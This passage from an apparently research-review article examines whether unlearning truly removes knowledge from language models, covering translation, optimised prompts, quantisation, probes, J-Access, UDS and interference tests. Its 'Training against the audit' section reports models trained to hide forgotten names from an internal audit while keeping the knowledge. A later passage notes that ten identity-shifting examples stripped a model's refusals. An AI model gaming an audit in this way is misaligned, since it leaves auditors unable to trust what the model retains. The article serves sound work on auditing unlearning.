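The LLMU model answered very few computer security questions in English. About half of those answers were right, but the questions might have been unusually easy. In Farsi, it answered over a third of the questions and got 47% of those right, about the same as the original model's accuracy on the whole set. This is good evidence that the knowledge remained, even though overall accuracy in Farsi was only 17.8% because the model left most questions unanswered. The RMU result is much weaker evidence. That model's overall accuracy doubled, but mainly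 because it answered twice as many questions, and its answers were right at a rate not far above guessing.

None of Doshi and Stickland's cues raised the same RMU model's biology score above 21.3%, but after they fine-tuned it on general web text, it scored 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for the original model. So a little training on unrelated text can undo unlearning even when a set of cues does not.

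A newer test of translation includes the never-taught comparison. Shao, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, 2026) chose events that happened after the release of Llama 3.1, such as Hurricane Helene in 2024. They taught the model facts about these events in ten languages, made it unlearn some of them in one language at a time, and tested it in all ten. Their never-taught model learned only the facts that the first model was meant to keep.

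Unlearning was usually weaker in the other languages. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. The six methods averaged between 0.02 and 0.15 in the language of unlearning and between 0.04 and 0.16 in the others. The original model scored 0.77, and the never-taught model scored 0.21 because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. On average, then, translation gave no sign that the unlearned models knew more than a model never taught the facts.

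Some clear failures don't show up in the averages. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 on the same facts in English, whereas after unlearning in English it scored only 0.01 in Bengali. A tester who tried only unlearning in English would have missed the problem. Rewording within a language rarely recovered anything, and scores changed by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points.

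These low scores do not prove that the facts were gone. Plain gradient ascent also reduced the score on facts the model was supposed to keep from 0.76 to 0.02, so that model had largely stopped giving useful answers. The facts also came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

### How much information a prompt can carry

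A tester can use software to search for a string of tokens that makes the forgotten answers more likely, instead of writing cues by hand. The string often looks meaningless. Optimised prompts can recover much more than rewording the question can, but the search can also put information into the prompt that was not in the model.

Feng and colleagues estimated how much. The earlier attack they examined placed 100 tokens before each biology question in WMDP. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each one can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so the whole prompt can carry

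$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits}.$$

The test has about 1,300 questions with four options, and the attacked model answered nearly 55% of them correctly. Picking one option out of four takes two bits, so specifying that many answers takes

$$1{,}300\times2\times0.55\approx1{,}430\text{ bits}.$$

The prompt could therefore hold enough information to produce the result by itself. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 55%, so the prompt would need to specify only 40% of the answers, which takes about 1,040 bits.

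However, this calculation gives the most information the prompt could hold, and an actual prompt may hold far less. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others. But it also tried to make the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original model's, which could have added knowledge to the prompt.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that model. When they placed the same prompt before questions to the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge.

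The prompt raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in a model that had not undergone unlearning. Part of that gain might have come from helping the model use biology it already knew. Whatever the cause, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could not attribute all of it to failed unlearning. The attack that Feng and colleagues examined raised accuracy by about 25 points, but on a different model, so subtracting one gain from the other would give only a rough estimate of what unlearning had left behind.

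Handwritten cues carry much less information. If a tester tries 64 rewordings and reports the best one, that choice can carry at most 6 bits (log₂ 64) of information about the answers to the whole test. That is far too little to explain hundreds of newly correct answers, provided that the same rewording rule applies to every question and contains no facts from the test.

### Rounding the weights

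Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory. Four-bit quantisation, for example, allows only 16 values within a group of weights. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, cite a 2025 finding by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that this rounding alone can restore much of the forgotten knowledge.

Rounding an unlearned model's weights can bring back knowledge that seemed lost, because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5. If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original. Rounding uses a fixed rule and no data from the forget set, so it cannot add the facts back. Any real recovery is therefore very strong evidence that the knowledge remained.

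If a model doesn't recover after quantisation, its weights may have moved too far for rounding to undo the change. Such failures may be common. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested 150 unlearned models, including comparisons before and after four-bit quantisation. Among models that seemed to have forgotten and still worked well, quantisation typically changed the overlap between their answers and the correct ones by only about an eighth. In some cases the overlap fell, because rounding can also make a model's answers worse. Large recoveries therefore can't have been common in this group, although all the models had only about a billion weights.

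### Reading the internal activity

Testers can also look inside the network for an answer that does not appear in its output. A simple way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used probes on image classifiers that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10. After two of the unlearning methods, the networks recognised none of the images from that class, but the probes identified about 92% of them, close to the original network's 94%.

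A probe on a never-taught network also identified 77% of the images, because general visual features were enough to distinguish most of them once the probe had learned the labels. Only the remaining 15 points count as a sign of hidden knowledge. A probe on a SCRUB network scored 75%, slightly below the never-taught network. Training a probe is a form of re-teaching, even though it doesn't change the network's weights.

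Song and colleagues' method, J-Access, reads words from the activations without training a classifier on the forgotten answers. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies this step directly to the activations of an earlier layer. It assumes that the earlier layer represents information the same way as the last one, but unlearning may change the representation without removing the information.

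J-Access instead uses the Jacobian lens, which first estimates what the later layers would do with the activations. Let *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the activations at layer ℓ and *h<sub>T</sub>* those at a later layer. The lens measures how much each number in *h<sub>T</sub>* changes when a number in *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> changes slightly, and averages this over ordinary text. The result is a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which gives a score for every token:

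$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell},\qquad z_\ell=W\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix that normally turns the last activations into token scores.

The test uses TOFU questions about a forgotten author that don't name the author. For each question, Song and colleagues examine a band of middle and later layers. They count the name as accessible if any part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer and position they check. They exclude questions for which the model produces the name, because ordinary tests already detect those cases.

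A never-taught model will sometimes have part of the right name among its top tokens by chance, so the raw share of accessible names is hard to interpret. Let *A* be that share for each model, measured on the same questions. J-Access is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{never-taught}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never-taught}}}.$$

If the shares are 70% for the unlearned model, 30% for the never-taught model and 90% for the original, J-Access is (70 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 0.67. A score of 0 means the names are no more accessible than in a never-taught model, and 1 means they are as accessible as before unlearning.

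Song and colleagues applied it to 398 publicly available models produced by eight unlearning methods. In 85% of them, the forgotten names were more accessible than in the never-taught model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median J-Access was 0.69. Models with similar scores on ordinary forgetting tests could have very different J-Access scores, even when the same method had produced them.

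The clearest failure was IdkNLL, a form of refusal training that teaches the model to reply "I don't know". All of its models were significantly above the never-taught level, and their median was 1.00. After this training, the names were still as accessible inside the network as in the original model. NPO had a median of 0.00, though about a quarter of its models were significantly above the never-taught level.

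Several checks suggest the measure detects something specific to the forgotten authors. The signal was absent for similar authors the models had never seen, and the results changed little when Song and colleagues recalculated the lens after unlearning.

### Predicting what relearning will recover

If J-Access measures hidden knowledge, models with high scores should be easier to restore. To test this, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the others. They counted an answer as recovered if its overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's overlap to at least half. They gave the never-taught model the same training and subtracted its recovery rate from those of the other models.

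Models with higher J-Access before relearning tended to recover more answers, with a rank correlation of 0.35, and to recover faster. The correlation between J-Access and the number of steps to recovery was −0.70, where −1 would mean that the models recovered in exact order from the highest score to the lowest. A model counted as recovered once the average probability of the held-out answers reached half its level in the original model.

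That is a strong relationship, but some of it may reflect how thoroughly each model had been unlearned on the surface. A lightly unlearned model may have both a high J-Access score and little to relearn. When Song and colleagues adjusted for ordinary forgetting and usefulness scores, the correlation with the share of recovered answers fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. They do not report the same adjustment for steps. The correlation with recovered answers was only 0.18 among models that had passed the ordinary forgetting test, which are the ones where testers most need a prediction.

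J-Access could not predict which individual facts would return, even in a broader version that also looks for words from the answers. When Song and colleagues fixed in advance whether high or low scores should predict recovery, this version's AUROC was 0.504, close to chance. They also report an AUROC of 0.555 for it. The best alternative, the answer's probability before relearning, reached only 0.582. Adding J-Access to the other measures improved prediction by 0.0002.

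Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning puts a single block on many facts, which would also explain held-out recovery. The strength of the block would then be a property of the whole model, and chance would largely determine which facts return first during relearning. Whether or not this explanation is right, a low J-Access score can't show that a model has lost a particular person's address.

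### Training against the audit

A developer who knows that testers will use J-Access might train the model to score well on it. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning objective. They tested two penalty strengths and no penalty, with three seeds for each. The table also includes models from other methods for comparison. UDS, a different internal measure, ranges from 0 when the knowledge is intact to 1 when it is erased to the level of a model that was never taught it.

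| Model | J-Access | UDS | Share of answers recovered by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Gradient difference, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | 70% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but relearning then recovered more answers, and UDS barely changed. The training had apparently hidden the names from the lens without removing what the model needed to produce them. The models from the other methods had not been trained to pass the audit, and among them a very low J-Access score did go with very little recovery.

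The penalty had a fairly small effect, and the result comes from one training method, so a better objective might have removed more. But as with relearning delay, a good score is weak evidence once the developer has trained for it. An auditor should keep at least one measure out of training, and relearning is a good choice because it tests whether the knowledge can come back.

### Activation patching

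The unlearning depth score (UDS) uses the original model to test what information remains in the unlearned model's activations. Lee, Kim and Jo give both models the same text from the forget set. At one layer, they replace the original model's activations with the unlearned model's at the positions where the model predicts the answer, then run the original model's remaining layers. If the original model can still predict the answer, the transplanted activations must contain the information it needs.

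They first do this with activations from a never-taught model. Let *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the resulting drop in the answer's average log-probability per token at layer ℓ. It shows how much the original model knew at that layer that the never-taught model did not. They ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less. Let *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the drop with activations from the unlearned model. The score for one fact is

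$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell a_\ell\,\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\,b_\ell/a_\ell\right)\right)}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}.$$

For example, suppose only two layers matter. Activations from the never-taught model cause drops of 1 and 3, and activations from the unlearned model cause drops of 0.2 and 1.5. The score is (0.2 + 1.5)/4, or about 0.43, so unlearning has removed less than half of what the never-taught model lacks.

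Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on models with a known history. A model with one billion weights that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496, close to the ideal of 0.5. They also compared 20 measures on 30 models that had learned the forget set and 30 that had not. UDS distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.722 for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct text. A measure of weight sensitivity closely related to the one in TRIAGE reached 0.712.

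The logit lens can overstate how much a model has forgotten. In one example, a model was trained to prefer "I don't know" so that it would unlearn that an invented author wrote "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while UDS gave 0.21 on the same scale. The answer could no longer be decoded from the middle layers with the logit lens, but the original model's later layers could still use almost all of the information there, so unlearning had mostly changed how the network represented the fact.

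UDS and J-Access give consistent results for IdkNLL. In every version Lee, Kim and Jo tested, IdkNLL scored between 0.04 and 0.25 on UDS. In one of these models, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while names and book titles scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" and so changes the network more deeply, whereas it is unrelated to a book title.

Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between J-Access and UDS across models. The correlation is negative because a high J-Access score suggests that knowledge remains, while a high UDS suggests that it is gone. The two scores can still appear to conflict for a given method. UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, had a median J-Access of 0.88, but the UNDIAL model that Lee, Kim and Jo selected for their ranking had a UDS of 0.87, which is above their threshold for erasure.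 These results may not conflict, because the median covers many models and the UDS only one, but neither score should be used alone to decide whether knowledge is gone.

One pass of training on the forget set brought back the unlearned models' answers, but their UDS changed little. Lee, Kim and Jo think this short training mostly reconnected the output to knowledge that was already in the middle layers. If so, the models mainly regained access to knowledge they still had, as the savings method assumes.

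UDS needs the original model and, for its full scale, a never-taught one. Without the never-taught model, the drops *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> still rank unlearned models in almost the same order, but nobody can tell which drop would count as complete removal. The score cannot exceed 1, so a network that unlearning has wrecked can score the same as one that has perfectly forgotten. So far, Lee, Kim and Jo have validated UDS only on TOFU, with short answers that a model had learned through fine-tuning.

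### Networks whose stored knowledge is visible

In a large model, all of these tests give only indirect evidence of what the weights contain. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small and simple enough that they could read the weights directly. Each network learned a logical rule. One rule, for example, divided 16 on-off inputs into four groups of four, and the network had to answer "yes" if all the inputs in at least one group were on.

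After training, each group is visible in the first layer's weights. Some neurons have clearly positive weights for exactly the inputs in a group and push the output towards "yes". Other neurons suppress false alarms. Kodama and colleagues treated one group as the knowledge to forget and tuned each unlearning method so that the network never recognised that group but still recognised the rest.

The researchers tried three methods, the first of which was gradient ascent. The second, called a task vector, trained a copy of the network further on the group and then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. The third distilled the original network into a new one, using only examples from the other groups.

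After gradient ascent or the task vector, the networks scored zero on the forgotten group, but their weights for it still pointed in almost the same direction as before. The distance between the two directions was at most 0.017, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is unrelated. In the distilled network, the distance was about 1, as expected for a network that started with random weights and never saw the group.

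Kodama and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 rounds and recorded when each one again recognised 80% of the forgotten cases. The table gives the median number of rounds among successful runs, for groups that shared no inputs.

| Method | Trained on the forgotten group | Trained only on other groups | Runs that failed with other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
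| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | none succeeded | 100% |

The distilled network is a reasonable substitute for a never-taught one. Relative to the 17 rounds it needed, the gradient ascent network shows savings of about 59% and the task vector network about 41%. So in a case where the remaining knowledge is visible, relearning speed correctly distinguishes the networks that kept it from the one that did not. The percentages are rough because the distilled network was unusually hard to teach when Kodama and colleagues trained it on all the groups together. It did not relearn the missing group within 60 rounds.

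They also examined how fine-tuning restored knowledge that its training data did not include. For each neuron and group, they compared the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights with the direction in which unlearning had moved them. After unlearning with the task vector, between 96% and 100% of the length of the fine-tuning movement lay along the same line as the unlearning movement, averaged over networks of different sizes. With four weights per group, a random movement would give about 42%. Since recognition of the group also returned, fine-tuning must largely have reversed the unlearning. The pattern was less consistent after unlearning with gradient ascent.

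The table also shows that 54% of the runs that trained only on other groups after gradient ascent failed to bring back the forgotten group within 60 rounds, even though it remained almost perfectly intact in the weights. A tester who saw only those failed runs would have wrongly concluded that the network had forgotten.

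## Interference from competing facts

Surviving knowledge can help a model relearn a fact faster or respond to a cue, but it can also slow the learning of a competing fact. Suppose a model seems to have forgotten that Orla Venn was born in Lisbon. If that fact is still in the weights, the model may be slower to learn that she was born in Oslo than a model that never learned a birthplace for her. A test for this interference never presents the forgotten answer during training, so it avoids re-teaching it.

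### One cue with two answers

Psychologists study competing memories with the A–B, A–C design, in which people learn to pair each cue A with an answer B and later with a different answer C. For example, someone might learn 96–CHAIR and then 96–BOOK. Interference is called proactive when the old pair makes 96–BOOK harder to learn or recall, and retroactive when the new pair makes CHAIR harder to recall. A comparison group learns two lists with unrelated cues, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from fatigue or simply from learning two lists.

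According to *Interference Theory*, a history of the subject, researchers studied the less intuitive proactive kind first. In the 1890s, John Bergström had people sort cards into piles, and they sorted more slowly once the piles had changed places. *Interference and Forgetting* describes John McGeoch's proposal in the 1930s that several answers can become attached to one cue and then compete when a person tries to recall one of them. On this view, the old answer may be intact but lose the competition. Later theorists added a second factor, which they called "unlearning" decades before computer scientists used the word. Delprato describes it as the weakening of the old association while people learn the new one.

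In *"Fate" of First-List Associations in Transfer Theory* (1959), Barnes and Underwood tried to separate competition between answers from weakening of the old associations. People learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then practised the same syllables with new adjectives for up to 20 rounds. In the final test they had plenty of time and could give both adjectives for each syllable, so they didn't have to choose between the old answer and the new one. After 20 rounds, they could produce only about half of the original adjectives. Competition for a single reply can't easily explain this, so Barnes and Underwood concluded that the old associations had weakened.

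In Tulving and Psotka's *Retroactive Inhibition in Free Recall* (1971), people learned up to six lists of 24 words, each with four words from each of six categories. The more lists they learned after the first, the fewer of its words they could recall unaided. Most of this loss disappeared when they were given the category names, so the later lists had mainly made the words harder to find.

The two results are compatible, because Tulving and Psotka's category names cued only the old words, while Barnes and Underwood's syllables cued both answers. Gardiner (1983) explains such differences by cue overload, the idea that a cue becomes less effective as more items are attached to it. Gardiner also warns that this explanation can become circular if researchers infer the overload from the poor recall it is meant to explain. By the time Bäuml (1996) reviewed the question, theories mostly attributed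 retroactive interference to failed retrieval. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite a 1968 study by Postman, Stark and Fraser for the finding that suppressed associations return once the interference stops, which is one reason to think that old answers survive.

### The competing-answer test

To use this on models, a tester could teach an unlearned model and a never-taught model the same wrong answer, such as Oslo for Orla Venn, chosen at random from the eleven wrong cities. If the unlearned model still retains Lisbon, it might learn Oslo more slowly than the never-taught model, revert to Lisbon during training, or return to Lisbon after training stops. Choosing Oslo rules out only one of the twelve cities, so it reveals log₂(12/11), or about 0.13 bits, of the 3.6 bits in the answer.

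Slower learning is the obvious prediction, but it may be the weakest of the three. Suppose the model gives each city a score and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. If training on Oslo could adjust the scores directly, it would change the score of city *j* in proportion to

$$[\,j=\text{Oslo}\,]-p_j,$$

where the bracket is 1 for Oslo and 0 for every other city, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the city's current probability. If the original model gives Lisbon 90% and divides the rest equally, the odds of Oslo start at 1 to 109. In a never-taught model, they start at 1 to 11. But if unlearning has pushed Lisbon down to one in 10,000, the odds of Oslo start at about 1 to 10, slightly better than in the never-taught model. A well-suppressed answer is no obstacle in this simple case, because it has almost no probability to lose.

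A real network can't adjust each score separately. Training on "Orla Venn was born in Oslo" might also remove whatever unlearning did to block questions about her, and Lisbon would then compete with Oslo again. Slower learning could therefore be a sign that the old answer survived, but general damage or resistance to fine-tuning would also slow learning. Earlier practice with her name could speed it up. If the two models learn Oslo equally fast, the effects of interference and practice may have cancelled out.

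The model's other answers are more informative. Barnes and Underwood let people give both adjectives, and a tester can do something similar by setting the new answer aside and calculating Lisbon's share of the remaining probability:

$$q=\frac{p(\text{Lisbon})}{1-p(\text{Oslo})}.$$

If the model has no preference among the other eleven cities, *q* is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it instead gives Oslo 95%, Lisbon 3% and each of the other ten 0.2%, it answers "Oslo" almost every time, but *q* is 3/5, or 0.6. Over many people, a *q* well above the never-taught model's would be strong evidence that the old answers survived, since nothing in the new training mentions them. The never-taught model is needed as a baseline because some cities are more popular guesses than others.

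A *q* far below 1/11 would also suggest that information remains, but it would not show that the model could still use the fact to answer correctly. Testers should measure *q* both before and after teaching the new answer, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.6 would suggest that the new training had undone the suppression.

The third prediction has to differ from the human version because people can recover an old answer by resting, but a network's weights stay the same when training stops. The tester has to continue training both models on unrelated facts until they begin to forget Oslo. If the earlier knowledge survived, the model that was once taught Lisbon would then return to that answer more often than the never-taught model gives it. Forgetting Oslo is not enough evidence, because the never-taught model will forget it too.

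If the old answer did not return, that would prove much less. The new answer might be too well learned, or the unrelated facts might keep the old one hidden. The tester also has to check that the model learned Oslo as a fact and not only as the ending of one sentence. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights learned new facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. It answered 78% of reworded questions correctly in that layout, but only 30% in its chat format. If an unlearned model said "Oslo" in one format and "Lisbon" in the other, that would show that Lisbon had survived, but not that it had returned after Oslo was forgotten.

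### Zhou's wrong answers

Zhou's experiment includes something close to the first part of this test. It trained two versions of the model on the correct element for Myrorak. The Wrong version had previously learned a false element, while the Control version had learned none. If the old answer interferes, the Wrong version should gain less from the same training. The table shows the difference between the two versions, with negative numbers meaning that Wrong did worse.

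| Seed | Early gain (nats) | Early gain after adjustment (nats) | Updates saved (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | −0.051 | −0.362 (−0.762 to 0.030) |
| 1 | 0.009 | −0.054 | −0.027 (−0.722 to 0.742) |
| 2 | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.195 (−0.406 to −0.002) |

The unadjusted gains average −0.002 nats, so having learned a competing answer made no overall difference. After Zhou adjusted for what each version could still express before relearning, all three estimates were slightly negative. The Wrong version also needed about 0.2 more updates on average, or 5% of the effort of learning a new fact. That is consistent with slight interference, but only one of the three ranges for updates excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

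Zhou points out that the comparison mixes two effects. Training the Wrong version to answer questions about Myrorak's element may have helped it, but the rival answer it learned may have held it back. A result near zero could mean neither effect exists or that they offset each other. Zhou leaves it to future work to find a control that trains the model on the question without consistently teaching one wrong answer.

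Interference was also much smaller than savings. The adjusted handicap averages 0.044 nats, while the advantage from having learned the correct answer was 0.170 nats in the same runs. If facts vary as much here as they did in Zhou's main comparison (a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats), a tester would need roughly 1,500 facts for an 80% chance of detecting a handicap of this size, and Zhou had 192. An interference test based on learning speed would therefore need a far larger experiment than a savings test.

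### Training on wrong answers to make a model forget

Some developers use competing answers as an unlearning method. Deeb and Roger wrote a sentence for every incorrect option in each multiple-choice question. For a question about the year Juan Carlos I of Spain became king, the model would train on sentences giving 1971, 1973 and 1978, but never the correct year, 1975. In the A–B, A–C design, each question (A) had one old answer (B) and three new ones (C).

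This lowered accuracy less than RMU or gradient difference did. One reason may be that three wrong answers split the probability, so none competes strongly with the correct one. Deeb and Roger also tried focusing their unlearning methods' training on the year by ignoring errors on the rest of the sentence, but this made no significant difference.

Retraining on the correct answers to other questions still brought back most of the held-out pretrained facts, even though the model had most recently learned three wrong answers for each one. So most of the old answers were still stored after the model learned contradictory ones, much as the words in Tulving and Psotka's study were still in memory after people learned later lists.

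The method might also reveal the answer by elimination. A model that has learned to associate Juan Carlos with 1978, 1971 and 1973 could find the correct year by choosing the only option it has not recently seen with his name. Retraining on other questions would reward this rule because it works for all of them. The weights would then contain information about the correct year by Deeb and Roger's criterion, even if training had erased the original memory.

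The invented birthdays suggest that the model did not recover the historical years by eliminating options. Elimination would have worked for the birthdays too, yet after this method retraining recovered almost none of them and far more of the years. A developer could avoid the risk of elimination by teaching one randomly chosen wrong answer and leaving out the other wrong options.

### Facts learned one after another

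In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied retroactive interference between facts. They trained language models with four and eight billion weights on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained the model either on one repeated statement or on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

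After training on all 20 facts, the smaller model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. A further experiment showed that the later training was responsible. O'Neill and colleagues taught 24 facts separately, each followed by the same ten others, and varied the style of training for both the original fact and the later ones. The table shows the final accuracy on the original fact.

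| Training on the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model had learned the original fact made almost no difference. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that training on repeated statements changed the weights more, so the size of the changes may explain part of the effect.

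In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it. The model kept a median of 69% of the increase in log probability. Of its 327 wrong answers about those facts, 225 contained something from a fact it had learned later. This looks like McGeoch's competition, with recent answers given in place of older ones that the model has not entirely lost.

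O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect because it relies on the probability of one sentence per fact and they did not show that the answers could be recovered. The later facts also answered different questions from the earlier ones. A model that answers a question about Zorvathine with a fact about something else may have learned a general tendency to repeat its most recent training data, which is a different kind of interference from two answers competing for the same question.

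### Old facts that return without relearning

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) calls apparent losses of this kind "spurious forgetting". In one experiment, a chat model with seven billion weights initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After it was trained for ten passes on ten examples designed to shift its identity, it refused none of them. It seems implausible that ten examples could erase the effects of extensive safety training, and the paper attributes such drops mainly to the model no longer applying what it knows to the task.

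Palit and colleagues found a case in which a model partly recovered forgotten facts while it was still learning new ones. They trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a hometown, they split the possible answers in half and gave each group answers from a different half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, then slowly declined.

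To explain this, they separated the change in the scores for each old fact *a* into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t).$$

Here *z<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) is the list of scores for possible answers after *t* steps of new training. The shared part *c*(*t*) is the average change over group A's facts of the same kind, and *v<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) is what remains for the individual fact. Early in training, the model learns that the new answers all come from one half of the possible answers. This raises the scores of that half for everyone, including people in group A, whose own answers are then outscored. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shared change starts to interfere with answering them, and training reverses it.

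When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse was therefore a loss of access, while the more lasting decline came from changes to individual facts. In a simplified version of the network, most of group A's correct answers still ranked first within their own half at the lowest point of the collapse. A measure like *q* would have detected them because it ignores the answers that currently dominate.

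The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, when it learned random facts about invented people. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, its old facts never came back, even after it had learned all the new ones, but most of them returned when Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. So a model can fail to give an old answer throughout later training and still have it stored in its weights. Palit and colleagues think the two cases differ because a product's type is a clue to its maker, which keeps the shared push useful, but the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

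In all these runs, the new facts were about new people or products, so they never contradicted the old ones. The return of group A's facts makes it plausible that Lisbon could return after unrelated training, but does not show that Lisbon would survive direct training on Oslo.

### An experiment on unlearned models

None of these studies taught the same wrong answers to an unlearned model and a never-taught model, so on this evidence the competing-answer test is still a proposal. An experiment could start by pretraining a small language model on text that includes the birth cities of 500 invented people, with each city drawn at random from a list of twelve. Teaching the facts during pretraining would avoid Deeb and Roger's concern that fine-tuned facts are unusually easy to remove. The never-taught models would be trained on text about the same people that omits their birthplaces, so that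 all the models had equal exposure to the names.

The tester would apply several unlearning methods and make a model like Kaleem's, in which the facts are deliberately suppressed but certainly still present. If the test can't distinguish that model from models that were never taught the facts, a negative result for the other methods wouldn't show that they erased the facts.

Every model would then learn one new, wrong city for each of the 500 people, along with cities for 500 people it had never encountered. The second group shows how quickly each model learns facts of this form when there is no old answer to compete. If *T* is the number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy, the estimate of interference is

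$$(T_{\text{old names}}-T_{\text{new names}})_{\text{unlearned}}-(T_{\text{old names}}-T_{\text{new names}})_{\text{never-taught}}.$$

Suppose the unlearned model takes 50 steps to learn the old names and 40 to learn the new ones, while the never-taught model takes 30 and 28. The unlearned model is slower on both, by 20 steps on the old names and 12 on the new ones, so only the 8-step difference is evidence of interference.

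The training should use varied sentences and a low learning rate, and the tester should check the model's general ability before and after it. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, teaching a model 30 facts in succession at a high learning rate cut its score on mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. A test that damages a model that badly might itself cause the model to lose the old answers.

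Finally, all the models would train on a few thousand unrelated facts, with frequent tests of *q* and of the answers they give, because old facts can return and fade again, as they did in Palit and colleagues' experiment. Suppose an unlearned model gets the new city wrong for 200 of the 500 people. If it has kept nothing of the original facts, about one in eleven of those errors, or 18, should be the person's original city by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4. Thirty original cities would be nearly three standard deviations too many. The tester would then compare that number with the counts from several never-taught models, since those models might also favour some cities over others.
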